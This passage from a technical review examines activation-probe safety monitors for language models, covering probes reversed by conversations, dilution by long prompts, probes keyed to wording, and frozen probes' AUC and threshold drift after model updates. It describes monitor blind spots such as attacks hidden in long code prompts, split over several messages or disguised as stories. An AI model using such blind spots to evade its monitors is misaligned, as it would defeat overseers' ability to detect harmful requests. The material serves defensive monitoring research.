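| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The new probe's margin similarly stayed positive for general questions after both conversations but turned negative for questions about the conversation's topic. A developer who checked the probe mid-conversation with general questions would therefore have found nothing wrong. The chakras result is the more convincing of the two, because the other conversation's topic involves questions like "Do you experience qualia?", whose correct answer is open to dispute.

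### Did the model's beliefs change, or only its role?

A live conversation with Gemma about consciousness had much the same effect as replaying another model's words. But reading about a topic was not enough to cause this effect. The margin barely moved after a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and moved only a little more after a story about a conscious language model.

In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. In the chakras conversation, adding one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers moved the margin much of the way back, but not above zero.

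Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representation follows the role the model is playing, while the model's underlying knowledge stays the same. The speed of the swings supports this, because a model that had lost a fact could hardly recover it one message later. But they had no measure of belief apart from the probe and the model's answers, which changed together. The direction might be more accurately labeled "answer that fits the current role", which in ordinary chat is usually the factual answer. Training the probe on opposite day made it work for that unusual role but not for the others.

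The changes were weaker in the smaller 12B model and almost absent in the 4B model, so larger models may be more prone to them. The effect of steering could also reverse: one direction pushed the model towards "yes" before any conversation, but towards "no" after the chakras conversation. It still worked as intended after the consciousness conversation. It is hard to predict which conversations will reverse a probe because so few were tested.

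### Attacks hidden in long prompts

Harm detectors can fail just because the input is long. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short. In the long test prompts, the request came before, after or between whole code repositories, and the harmless versions averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

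The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose the 100 tokens of an attack score 10 each, all other tokens score 0, and the alarm threshold is 1. In a 500-token prompt the average is 2, which raises the alarm, but in a 900,000-token prompt it is about 0.001, so the probe misses the attack.

Using the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution but causes false alarms. If each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens raises a false alarm 0.1% of the time and one of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. The results show both problems:

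| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention (learned weighted average) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax (highest scores) | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest average over any 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
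| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

MultiMax adds up the highest token score along each of several learned directions. A version with 20 directions flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Averaging scores over 10 neighbouring tokens before taking the maximum works better, because one stray token rarely triggers a flag and the rest of the prompt can't lower an attack's score. A design found by AlphaEvolve, Google's automated system for improving programs, did about as well. Training on long prompts also solved the problem but cost 22 times as much.

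Although the 10-token probe learned only from short prompts, it caught 97% of long attacks. The activations must therefore still contain the signal in long prompts, and most of the failure comes from how a probe combines the scores of individual tokens.

### Probes that detect wording instead of harm

Other probes learn the wrong thing from the start. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models to detect malicious requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the training datasets. But probes trained on ordinary instructions and a set called ForbiddenQuestions caught only 0 to 15% of the harmful requests in two other datasets.

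Random guessing would have caught half, so the probes had learned a pattern that made them do worse than chance. One likely explanation is grammatical form. If the harmful training examples are mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly instructions, a probe can learn to classify every instruction as harmless.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of wording by having GPT-4o replace the dangerous parts of harmful requests while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63 to 92% of these harmless requests. After GPT-4o rephrased the requests, the probes classified 83 to 100% of them correctly. Individual words also affected the probes, which flagged 40 to 80% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in XSTest.

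The original task may not have required understanding harm, because a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases reached 84 to 100% accuracy on it. Wang and colleagues report accuracy but not AUC, so some of the loss on new datasets could also come from a shifted threshold. The models themselves could recognise harm, since they classified at least 96.5% of the requests in each dataset correctly when asked directly. Balani and Panda's probes ranked XSTest's English requests almost perfectly, so the activations can support a better detector.

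### What the training data needs, and what it can't fix

A probe's two sets of training examples should differ in the concept and as little else as possible. Both sets should include negated statements for a truth probe, and questions, instructions and dangerous-sounding words for a harm probe. Kramár and colleagues included harmless cybersecurity questions in their training data, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Their 10-token probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of new questions of this kind, compared with 14.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash when it was asked to classify them.

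Training on more varied data also helps truth probes transfer. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested probes on unfamiliar datasets in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. According to Ying and colleagues' summary of the results, probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy, while those trained on more than 40 transferred reliably.

A detector's training prompts should also have the same format as the prompts it will be used on. Poulis and colleagues found that putting "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one from the bare statements. In some layers, probes trained on bare statements did much worse when this question was added. But probes trained on arithmetic transferred better to simple facts when both the training and test prompts included such a question.

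Some failures remained even with harder or more relevant training data:

- **Problems with several steps.** A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country had an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five cities, where a probe trained on such lists reached 0.82. Training on two-step arithmetic gave an AUC below 0.65 on three-step arithmetic. If the model has not worked out the answer by the last token, a probe has nothing to detect there. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could solve these problems.
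- **Attacks spread over several messages.** Kramár and colleagues trained on artificial examples of these, but their 10-token probe still missed 26% of new ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%.
- **Attacks disguised as stories.** The training data contained none of these, and the 10-token probe missed 42%. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%, so even a much more expensive detector did not solve the problem.

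Kramár and colleagues reduced the overall error by passing uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This can correct a probe's mistake only if the probe's score falls in the uncertain range. If a conversation reverses the score completely, as in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, the wrong score can fall outside that range, and the case is then not passed to the second model.

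## Does a frozen monitor still rank inputs correctly after the model is updated?

The detectors in the previous section failed because the text changed. A monitor can also fail on the same text after the developer updates the model. A frozen monitor is one that the developer leaves unchanged, including its threshold, during such an update. Two studies from 2026 measured whether frozen probes still score the inputs they should catch above the others. Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* found that routine fine-tuning often damages the probes, while Tsatsos found that they survive much heavier training with almost no loss.

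### Twelve updates to two chat models

Duan trained linear probes on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then applied them unchanged to twelve updated versions of these models. Five of the updates were kinds of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so the model needs less memory.

The other seven used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small correction to each weight matrix W while leaving W itself unchanged. The model then computes with W + BA, where B and A are narrow matrices. Duan trained one correction on general instructions, one on refusing harmful requests, and one on rewriting text to remove private data, and tested each both as a separate add-on and merged into the weights. The seventh update used QLoRA, which trains the correction on a model already quantised to 4 bits, in this case for refusal.

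With four monitors, six layers and five probes per layer, this makes 2,880 combinations, which Duan calls cells. Three kinds of quantisation were not available for Gemma, which left 2,520 cells. A fall in AUC of at least 0.05 counts as a big drop.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, all five kinds | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
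| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Separate and merged LoRA gave almost identical results, so the damage comes from the new weights rather than from how the developer serves them. The two rows therefore count one result twice. The 1,680 fine-tuned cells come from only four trained corrections for each of two models, and the five probes at each layer share most of their training data. Duan's confidence intervals are too narrow because they treat the cells as independent.

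The contrast with quantisation is large enough to hold despite this, but the contrast between LoRA and QLoRA may not be. When Duan repeated the refusal training with three random seeds, the median change in AUC varied by up to 0.024, more than the 0.020 gap between LoRA and QLoRA. The QLoRA row also covers only refusal training, while the LoRA rows average over three kinds of training.

### Private data and refusal

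Results varied even more across monitors than across updates. The last column of this table shows roughly how much distance between the two groups was lost, calculated from Duan's medians with the earlier formula AUC = Φ(d/√2).

| Monitor | What it separates | Median AUC before | Median change | Big drops | Separation lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Text with and without personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 31% |
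| Harmful requests | Harmful and harmless prompts | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 12% |
| High stakes | Artificial high- and low-stakes prompts | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 12% |
| Refusal | Unsafe XSTest prompts and safe ones that resemble them | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 8% |

These rates include the quantised models, which had only 16 big drops in total. After fine-tuning alone, the rate must be between 82% and 86% for private data and at most 12% for refusal.

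Part of this spread comes from the AUC scale. If every monitor lost a fifth of its separation, AUC would fall by 0.053 for private data and 0.018 for refusal, and only the private-data monitor would have a big drop. The last column suggests that the private-data monitor really is more fragile than the other three, which are fairly similar.

Duan suggests that personal details may be encoded along directions in which activations vary little, and that fine-tuning can easily shift these directions. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates also trained the model to handle private data differently. This may have contributed, but it can't be the main cause, because in a later test the monitor lost 0.13 to 0.15 after each of three updates, and these included safety training.

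The refusal monitor worked almost as well after refusal training as before, and Duan also concludes from this that retraining a behaviour need not spoil its monitor. But this monitor was trained to recognise unsafe requests, not to predict whether the model would refuse them. The result fits the earlier pattern that a model's recognition of its input survives fine-tuning better than its response does.

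A small change in AUC can hide a larger loss at the low false-positive rates where monitors operate. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the harmful-request monitor's detection rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

### Successors of four base models

Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied each one, unchanged, to two successors, the developer's chat model and a distilled reasoning model. DeepSeek had made the reasoning model by fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its larger R1 model. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest prompts and held out a whole type of prompt for each test. For example, a probe tested on "kill a Python process" and "kill a person" had not been trained on other prompts that play on a word's two meanings.

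| Base model | Successor | Rotation | XSTest AUC, base → successor | AUC of a retrained probe | Change in AUC on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 → 0.875 | 0.881 | −0.010 |
| | chat | 33.6° | 0.878 → 0.872 | 0.899 | +0.016 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 → 0.897 | 0.930 | +0.042 |
| | chat | 24.2° | 0.908 → 0.925 | 0.948 | +0.024 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 → 0.903 | 0.923 | +0.011 |
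| | chat | 17.4° | 0.899 → 0.926 | 0.951 | +0.053 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 → 0.942 | 0.958 | −0.015 |
| | chat | 17.1° | 0.931 → 0.938 | 0.948 | +0.011 |

OR-Bench is a set of prompts that the probes never trained on. Across both sets, the AUC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053, and the size of the rotation did not predict the change. Under distillation, the direction for unsafe requests rotated about as much as 38 directions built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How".

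The probes kept working after the update, but they were mediocre detectors of harmful requests even on the base models. There, at their default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, which sound harmful, compared with 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions. They caught 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts. Their AUC on OR-Bench was 0.67 to 0.84, against 0.64 for a classifier that saw only the text, so they partly detect alarming language. "Sounds harmful" would be a more accurate label than "harmful request", both before and after the update.

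### Why the two results differ

Part of the disagreement arises because the studies compare the frozen probe with different baselines. Tsatsos compares the probe's AUC on the successor with its AUC on the base model. This comparison misses some of the damage from the update, because harmful and harmless prompts were easier to separate in all eight successors than in their base models. In the chat version of Qwen2.5 14B, the frozen probe's AUC was 0.027 higher than before the update but 0.025 lower than a retrained probe's.

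Over the eight successors, the frozen probe scored 0.020 below the retrained one on average. Duan started from chat models, which already had this gain, and retraining recovered nearly all of the loss there. The median gap between the frozen and retrained probes after LoRA should therefore be close to the whole fall of 0.037, which is less than twice the average gap for the eight successors. Duan's results also include many much larger falls, which several differences between the set-ups might explain.

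| | Duan | Tsatsos |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Two chat models, 2 and 7 billion parameters | Four base models, 7 to 32 billion parameters |
| Updates | Quantisation, LoRA, QLoRA | Distillation, full chat training |
| Monitors | Four, one of them on XSTest | XSTest only |
| Layers | Six fixed layers, all counted | One layer, chosen on the training prompts |
| Tokens | The last one | Average of the last eight |
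| Prompt format | Chat template | Raw text |

The choice of monitor explains much of the difference between the two studies, since both found little change on XSTest, the one dataset they share. But XSTest probes are not always stable. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) followed Duan's set-up for Qwen2.5 3B and 7B and fine-tuned the models on only 256 or 512 examples of refusal. Ordinary XSTest probes lost 0.05 to 0.10 of AUC, averaged over six layers. Duan reported a median, which a few bad layers would barely change even if they lowered the average. That may explain part of the difference from Duan's result, but the details of the fine-tuning could matter too.

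The kind of training might explain the disagreement. An update aimed at refusal could do more to disturb the activations that a harm probe reads than much longer training on reasoning examples. The amount of training does not explain it, because distillation on 800,000 examples is far heavier than a small LoRA correction. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also tested one model per family that had been trained from the base by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had barely moved, and the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002.

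Token position is a strong candidate explanation. In a chat template, the last token of the prompt is part of the marker that opens the model's answer. Chat training seems to change a lot there, since about 40% of the chat-only latents that Dumas and colleagues found fire mostly on template tokens. The last eight tokens of a raw prompt are instead the user's own words, and averaging over them shrinks any change that affects only one token.

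*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, by Shire and Kim, provides some evidence that how well a frozen probe ranks inputs after an update may depend on which tokens it reads. When the probes read the average over the prompt's tokens, AUC changed by no more than 0.006 in any of 18 comparisons before and after public updates. When they read the last position of the template instead, AUC fell by as much as 0.048 for one update, from the base version of OLMo 2 7B to its supervised fine-tuned version. Shire and Kim also chose the layer again for that test, so token position may not be the only cause. Duan found a similar pattern in 12 cells, where probes lost 0.082 when they read the model's response and 0.030 when they read the prompt.

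The evidence is mixed on whether the choice of layer matters. Tsatsos checked every layer with a simpler probe and found no loss above 0.030, so the choice of layer cannot explain why those probes kept working. In Shire and Kim's data, losses at layers other than the chosen one reached 0.106, or 0.157 when the probe used the software's default settings. A developer who keeps only the best layer would therefore see smaller losses than Duan's figures suggest.

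Prompt format has not been tested as a separate cause. Both studies kept the format the same before and after the update, but Tsatsos ran chat models on raw text, outside the format they were trained for. Some of the changes from chat training may appear only when the template is present. Testing this would require varying the monitor, token position and format one at a time, with the same model and update. Shire and Kim also fine-tuned a Mistral model with LoRA nine times and saw a median fall of only 0.009. They compare this with Duan's 0.037 and with Bakker and Louizos's results, and call the difference unexplained.

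### Supervised fine-tuning does most of the damage

*Fighting the drift*, a 2026 submission described by Shire and Kim, examines which stage of chat training makes a probe unreliable. It applies frozen probes to OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3 4B after the supervised, preference and reinforcement-learning stages, and compares each one with a probe retrained on the updated model. Most of the gap between the frozen and retrained probes appeared after supervised fine-tuning.

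In Shire and Kim's tests on OLMo 2 7B, a frozen probe ranked inputs almost as well as a new one after each update. On the supervised fine-tuned model, a probe trained on the base model had an AUC of 0.976, compared with 0.986 for a probe trained on the fine-tuned model itself. That second probe then scored 0.9864 on the preference-trained model, where a new probe scored 0.9863, so nothing was lost at that stage. The input also changed from raw text to a chat template between the base and supervised models, which may explain some of the 0.010 loss there.

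*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probe directions across the training stages of two OLMo models. The directions, too, barely changed after supervised fine-tuning. Those from any two later stages had a cosine of at least 0.998, a rotation of less than 4 degrees. The base model's direction differed more from these, with a cosine of 0.72 (about 44 degrees) in the 7B model and 0.83 (about 34 degrees) in the 32B model.

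The signal also becomes clearer at the supervised stage. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), retrained probes on OLMo 2 7B improved from 0.787 to 0.953 at that stage and then levelled off. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that truth probes made fewer errors on post-trained versions of OLMo-3 than on the base models, however many labelled examples they trained on. So a frozen probe trained on a base model probably misses an improvement at the supervised stage, even if its AUC does not fall.

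### Has the signal moved or disappeared?

A frozen probe can fail because the model no longer represents the property, or because the property now lies along another direction. To distinguish these, Duan retrained probes on the updated models in 42 cells. The retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. At that rate, a probe that had fallen from 0.85 to 0.72 would return to about 0.847. In most of these cells, then, the updated model still represented the property in a way that a linear probe could detect.

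This is good evidence of drift rather than erasure, but it doesn't prove that the same feature survived. A retrained probe may use any direction that separates the labelled examples, including one the old probe ignored. For instance, personal information often contains digits and capital letters, which many directions could encode.

### Mapping new activations back to old ones

If the activations have only moved, a developer may be able to move them back. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and the new model, which gives pairs of activations, x from the old model and x′ from the new one. The aim is a matrix A that makes Ax′ as close as possible to x. One standard way to fit it is to

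minimise Σᵢ ‖A x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

over the pairs. The frozen probe then reads Ax′ instead of x′. Nobody has to label anything, and one map per layer serves every monitor at that layer, but the developer needs access to the old model to fit it.

Duan tried this on 216 cells, and the map repaired all 111 that needed it. A repair meant recovering at least half of the lost AUC or bringing it back above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but typical results were much better. The private-data monitor's AUC returned to 0.853–0.861, against 0.855 before the update, and the harmful-request monitor's to 0.954–0.958, against 0.951. Random rotations and maps fitted on wrongly matched pairs made the probes worse, so not just any transformation works.

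The repair may be less reliable in other settings. According to Shire and Kim, the maps in *Fighting the drift* closed much of the gap, but sometimes did worse than the retrained probe and sometimes worse than even the frozen one. A map that restores the ranking also may not restore the false-positive rate at the old threshold.

Duan trained a predictor to estimate how much an update changes a monitor's AUC, using facts available before the update is evaluated, such as the layer, the probe's original accuracy and how well it separated the two groups. On updates, monitors or models left out of the predictor's training, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.67 to 0.72 with the real changes, compared with 0.58 to 0.64 for simple averages of past results. The estimates can help a developer decide which monitors to check first, but they are too weak to replace the checks.

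### Anchors in place of coordinates

Bakker and Louizos avoid a map by describing each activation in relation to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. For each anchor a, they compute the angle between the activation x and the anchor's activation:

s(x, a) = arccos( x · a / (‖x‖ ‖a‖) )

With 300 anchors, each input is represented as a list of 300 angles, and the probe is applied to that list. If an update rotated all activations together, including the anchors, the angles would not change. The list also has the same length for every model, so the same probe can be used on models whose activations differ in size. The preferred version of the method first joins the activations from many layers into one long vector.

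These are the changes in AUC on XSTest after the refusal training described above, with 256 and then 512 training examples:

| Model and update | Ordinary probe | Anchors, one layer at a time | Anchors, six layers joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, LoRA | −0.097, −0.080 | −0.068, −0.040 | −0.033, −0.036 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, QLoRA | −0.093, −0.098 | −0.074, −0.071 | −0.042, −0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | −0.081, −0.051 | −0.130, −0.065 | −0.003, −0.004 |
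| Qwen2.5 7B, QLoRA | −0.048, −0.058 | −0.067, −0.075 | −0.001, −0.012 |

Joining the layers seems to matter more than using anchors. With one layer at a time, using anchors worked somewhat better than an ordinary probe on the 3B model but worse on the 7B model. Training an ordinary probe on the same six joined layers would show how much the anchors contribute.

The argument about rotation does not explain the good results either. In this table the anchors' activations come from the old model, so rotating the new activations changes their angles to the anchors. Rotations should cancel when the anchors are recomputed with the updated model. When Bakker and Louizos did this, single-layer probes on the 7B model improved, but the joined version stayed about the same or got worse.

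Anchors are more clearly useful when a developer replaces the model with an unrelated one. Ordinary probes moved between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B did no better than chance on trivia questions, although both models have activations of the same length. Anchored probes from another model detected unsafe answers in six models with an AUC of 0.864 on one dataset and 0.836 on another. Anchored probes trained on the model itself reached 0.949 and 0.875. Results were uneven on newer model families. A transferred probe for correct mathematics scored 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, while one trained on that model reached about 0.79, so the activations contained a signal that the transferred probe missed.

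Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, compared anchors with a map restricted to rotations in 30 pairings of six models. They fitted the map on 600 unlabelled sentences. Over four tasks, rotated probes had a median AUC about 0.11 higher than anchored ones. Bakker and Louizos take their anchors from the monitored task's own data, so using neutral sentences may put their method at a disadvantage.

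Alpman and Altun also found that more flexible maps matched the activations better than rotations did but transferred the probes less well. A flexible map shrinks some directions more than others, and the monitored property may lie along one that it shrinks. If the same holds for model updates, a close fit between old and new activations is poor evidence that a repaired monitor works, so a developer would need to test it on some labelled prompts.

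## Does a frozen alarm threshold still mean what it meant?

An update can make a probe's alarm go off fifteen times as often on harmless prompts even when its ranking of prompts, and so its AUC, barely changes.

### From 1,000 false alarms to 15,000

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A developer who is willing to flag 1% of them sets the threshold at 2.33. Harmful prompts have the same spread around a mean of 2, so the alarm catches 37% of them.

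If an update adds the same vector d to every activation, every score w · x + b changes by w · d, regardless of the prompt. Suppose this raises all scores by 1.3. The threshold is now only 1.03 standard deviations above the harmless mean, and 15% of harmless prompts score above it.

| Change to every score | False alarms per 100,000 harmless prompts | Harmful prompts caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
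| None | 1,000 | 37% | 0.921 |
| Up by 1.3 | about 15,000 | 83% | 0.921 |
| Down by 1.3 | 14 | 5% | 0.921 |

If 100 harmful prompts arrive along with the 100,000 harmless ones, about 1 alarm in 28 is correct before the update. After the upward shift, about 1 in 180 is correct, and there may be more false alarms than reviewers can handle. The downward shift is worse for safety. It is also easier to miss, because a fall from 1,000 false alarms to 14 looks like an improvement.

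### Sixteen public updates

Shire and Kim measured how often this happens in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts, kept the layer with the best AUC before the update, and set each threshold to flag 1% of a stored set of harmless prompts. They then applied the same probe and threshold to the updated model. The study covers 16 public updates, two of them tested on two datasets, for a total of 18 update-dataset pairs, or cells.

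A guard fails closed if its false-positive rate at least doubles, and fails open if the rate falls to half or less. In the first phase of the study, 8 of 9 cells failed closed. In the second, 2 of 9 failed closed and 1 failed open. These are some of the results:

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base → chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
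| Gemma 2 9B, base → chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base → supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B base → Llama 3.1 8B base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base → chat | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, supervised → preference training | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 → v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

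The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, in the first row. The factor of 17.4 is an average over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts, so it doesn't exactly equal 15.12/1.01. The worked example above closely resembles this case. The AUC changed by at most 0.0058 in each of the 18 cells, so Duan's criteria, which flag a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 or an AUC below 0.70, would have flagged none of them.

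In all ten cells that failed closed, the alarm caught more harmful prompts but also raised more false alarms. In the one cell that failed open, detection fell by half while AUC fell by 0.004. That release also changed how the model encodes token positions, and one case is not enough to estimate how common such failures are.

Four of the ten are close calls, because their range over the random splits includes a factor of 2. A threshold that flags 1% of 1,000 prompts depends on roughly the ten highest scores, so it is imprecise even without an update. The standard deviation of the resulting false-positive rate is √(0.01 × 0.99/1,000), or 0.3 percentage points, almost a third of the target. Shire and Kim also tested whether each updated model missed the target by more than the original model did. On the dataset they used for seven of the updates, only two models (Mistral and Gemma 2) clearly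 did at a 1% target, compared with six at 5%.

By the doubling rule, though, a 5% target looks safer, with 5 cells failing closed instead of 10. This is partly arithmetic, because the same rise in scores multiplies a looser threshold's false alarm rate by a smaller factor, even though it can add more false alarms. In the worked example, a 5% threshold sits at 1.64, and raising every score by 1.3 takes the rate to 36.5%. That is 7 times the target instead of 15 times, but it adds about 31,500 false alarms per 100,000 harmless prompts instead of 14,000.

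### Are updates to base models worse?

The counts suggest that turning a base model into a chat model breaks thresholds and that later updates mostly don't, but the two phases of the study differ in too many ways to establish this. In the first phase, every update started from a base model, and both versions were given raw text. In the second, almost all the models were chat models given prompts in their own chat template, and the probe averaged over only the user's words. For three updates, the text around the user's words also changed, for example because the newer model adds a default system message. Shire and Kim chose the second set of updates by a rule fixed in advance, but no written rule survives for the first set.

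A frozen threshold can fail in the opposite direction when the probes read different tokens at a newly chosen layer. When the probes read the last position of the template instead, three of the nine cells in the second phase failed open and none failed closed. For the update from Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B (both chat versions), the false-positive rate more than doubled with one choice of tokens and layer and halved with the other.

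Other results do support the idea that base models are the harder case. In OLMo 2, the step from base model to supervised fine-tuning multiplied the false-positive rate by 5.9, while the next two steps each multiplied it by less than 1.1. *The Base Case*, an anonymous submission from October 2026 that Shire and Kim describe, tested probes across the training stages of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, with thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate. Rankings stayed stable while the thresholds drifted, and updates to an already post-trained model moved the thresholds less than updates to a base model.

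The content of the training data also matters. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B v0.1 with LoRA on general instructions and, separately, on safety data. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with general data and 21 times with safety data. After 100 steps, it was 1.4 and 10 times the target. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the probe's harmful side, though they ran each kind of training only once. The average movement was almost perpendicular to the probe's direction (a cosine of 0.04 after 25 steps of safety training), but it was large enough that its small component along that direction still mattered.

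### Mean and spread

A uniform shift explains only part of what happened, because updates also change how widely the scores spread. Shire and Kim therefore describe the harmless scores by two numbers before the update, their mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and two after it, μ₁ and σ₁. Their model moves each old score s to

s′ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀) σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the moved scores reach the old threshold.

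Suppose scores are normally distributed, and their mean rises from 0 to 0.5 and their standard deviation from 1 to 1.4. With the threshold fixed at 2.33, the higher mean alone would raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 3.4%, and the wider spread alone would raise it to 4.8%. Together they raise it to 9.6%, because the threshold is now only (2.33 − 0.5)/1.4 = 1.31 standard deviations above the mean.

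In the second phase, the model's estimate of the change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 90.5% of 63 cells (the nine updates at seven layers each). Using the shift without the spread, the estimate was this accurate in 73%. These figures overstate the accuracy of both versions, because the rate hardly changed in most cells. In the 22 where it did, the full model was this accurate in 77% and the shift alone in 41%. The model's new mean and spread also come from the same prompts used to measure the new false-positive rate, so its estimates explain changes after the fact rather than forecast them.

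Shire and Kim recorded their predictions in their own repository, mostly before the results. Of 107 predictions, 69 held, 24 failed, 8 were unsupported or refuted, and 6 had no clear outcome. In at least 16 of the 24 failures, they had expected a larger effect than they found. They also wrongly predicted that a plain shift would account for the new false-positive rate. Their prediction that longer fine-tuning would do more damage was unsupported, since the damage was greatest after 25 steps with every dataset. They did not predict the headline counts of cells that failed closed or open, and they fixed the cut-offs of double and half only after the first scores existed.

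### Finding the damage without new labels

A developer can estimate the new false-positive rate from the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold. After running them through the updated model, the developer calculates

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

where T is the threshold and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution used earlier. G is the estimated factor by which the false-positive rate has changed. In the example above it is about 9.6. The check raises a warning if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

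Shire and Kim tried this on every second layer of the first-phase models, 156 cells in all. On average, about 103 were damaged, meaning that the real rate had at least doubled or halved.

| Check | Damaged cells caught | Undamaged cells correctly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUC (Duan's criteria) | 2% | 100% |
| Estimated rate, G | 92% | 90% |
| Counting stored prompts above the threshold | 94% | 89% |
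| Any change in the distribution of scores (Kolmogorov–Smirnov test) | 97% | 54% |

Counting alarms on the stored prompts works about as well as the formula, so a developer does not need the normal approximation. Checking for any change in the scores is less useful because it also raised a warning for nearly half of the undamaged cells. The estimate was weakest for Qwen2.5, where only about three layers were damaged and it caught one on average.

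### Resetting the threshold

If the false-positive rate has moved, the developer can easily correct it by scoring the stored harmless prompts with the updated model and picking a new threshold that flags 1% of them. In the nine cells of the first phase, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. This method requires no labeling or changes to the probe, but the developer must have kept the prompts, not just their old scores. Mapping the new activations back to the old ones is less reliable. The rate remained off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one kind of map and in 13 of 27 with another.

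Resetting the threshold also removes the extra detection that came with the false alarms. On one dataset, Mistral's alarm caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update, 79% after it with the old threshold, and 35% after the reset. On the other dataset, the figures were 71%, 89% and 63%. In the remaining seven cells, detection after the reset was close to or above its level before the update.

A developer without stored prompts might adjust the threshold to keep flagging the same share of live traffic. If 1% of traffic is harmful, and the alarm flags 40% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones, it flags 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 40%, or about 1.4% of all prompts. If the harmful share then rises to 5% around the time of the update, harmful prompts fill most of the 1.4%, and the threshold rises to keep the total the same. This makes the alarm less sensitive just as attacks become more common.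 When Shire and Kim simulated this change, the false-positive rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and detection fell to 21–23% on one dataset and about 32% on the other.

All these checks and repairs assume that nobody has tampered with the update or the stored prompts. Tampering with either could hide a failure or make the reset threshold useless.

### Which harmless prompts?

Resetting the threshold gives the intended false-positive rate on the prompts used to reset it. In *The Base Case*, the reset restored that rate only when the harmless inputs came from the population the developer had used to validate the threshold. The alarm will flag 5% of harmless prompts in deployment only if that population resembles what users send.

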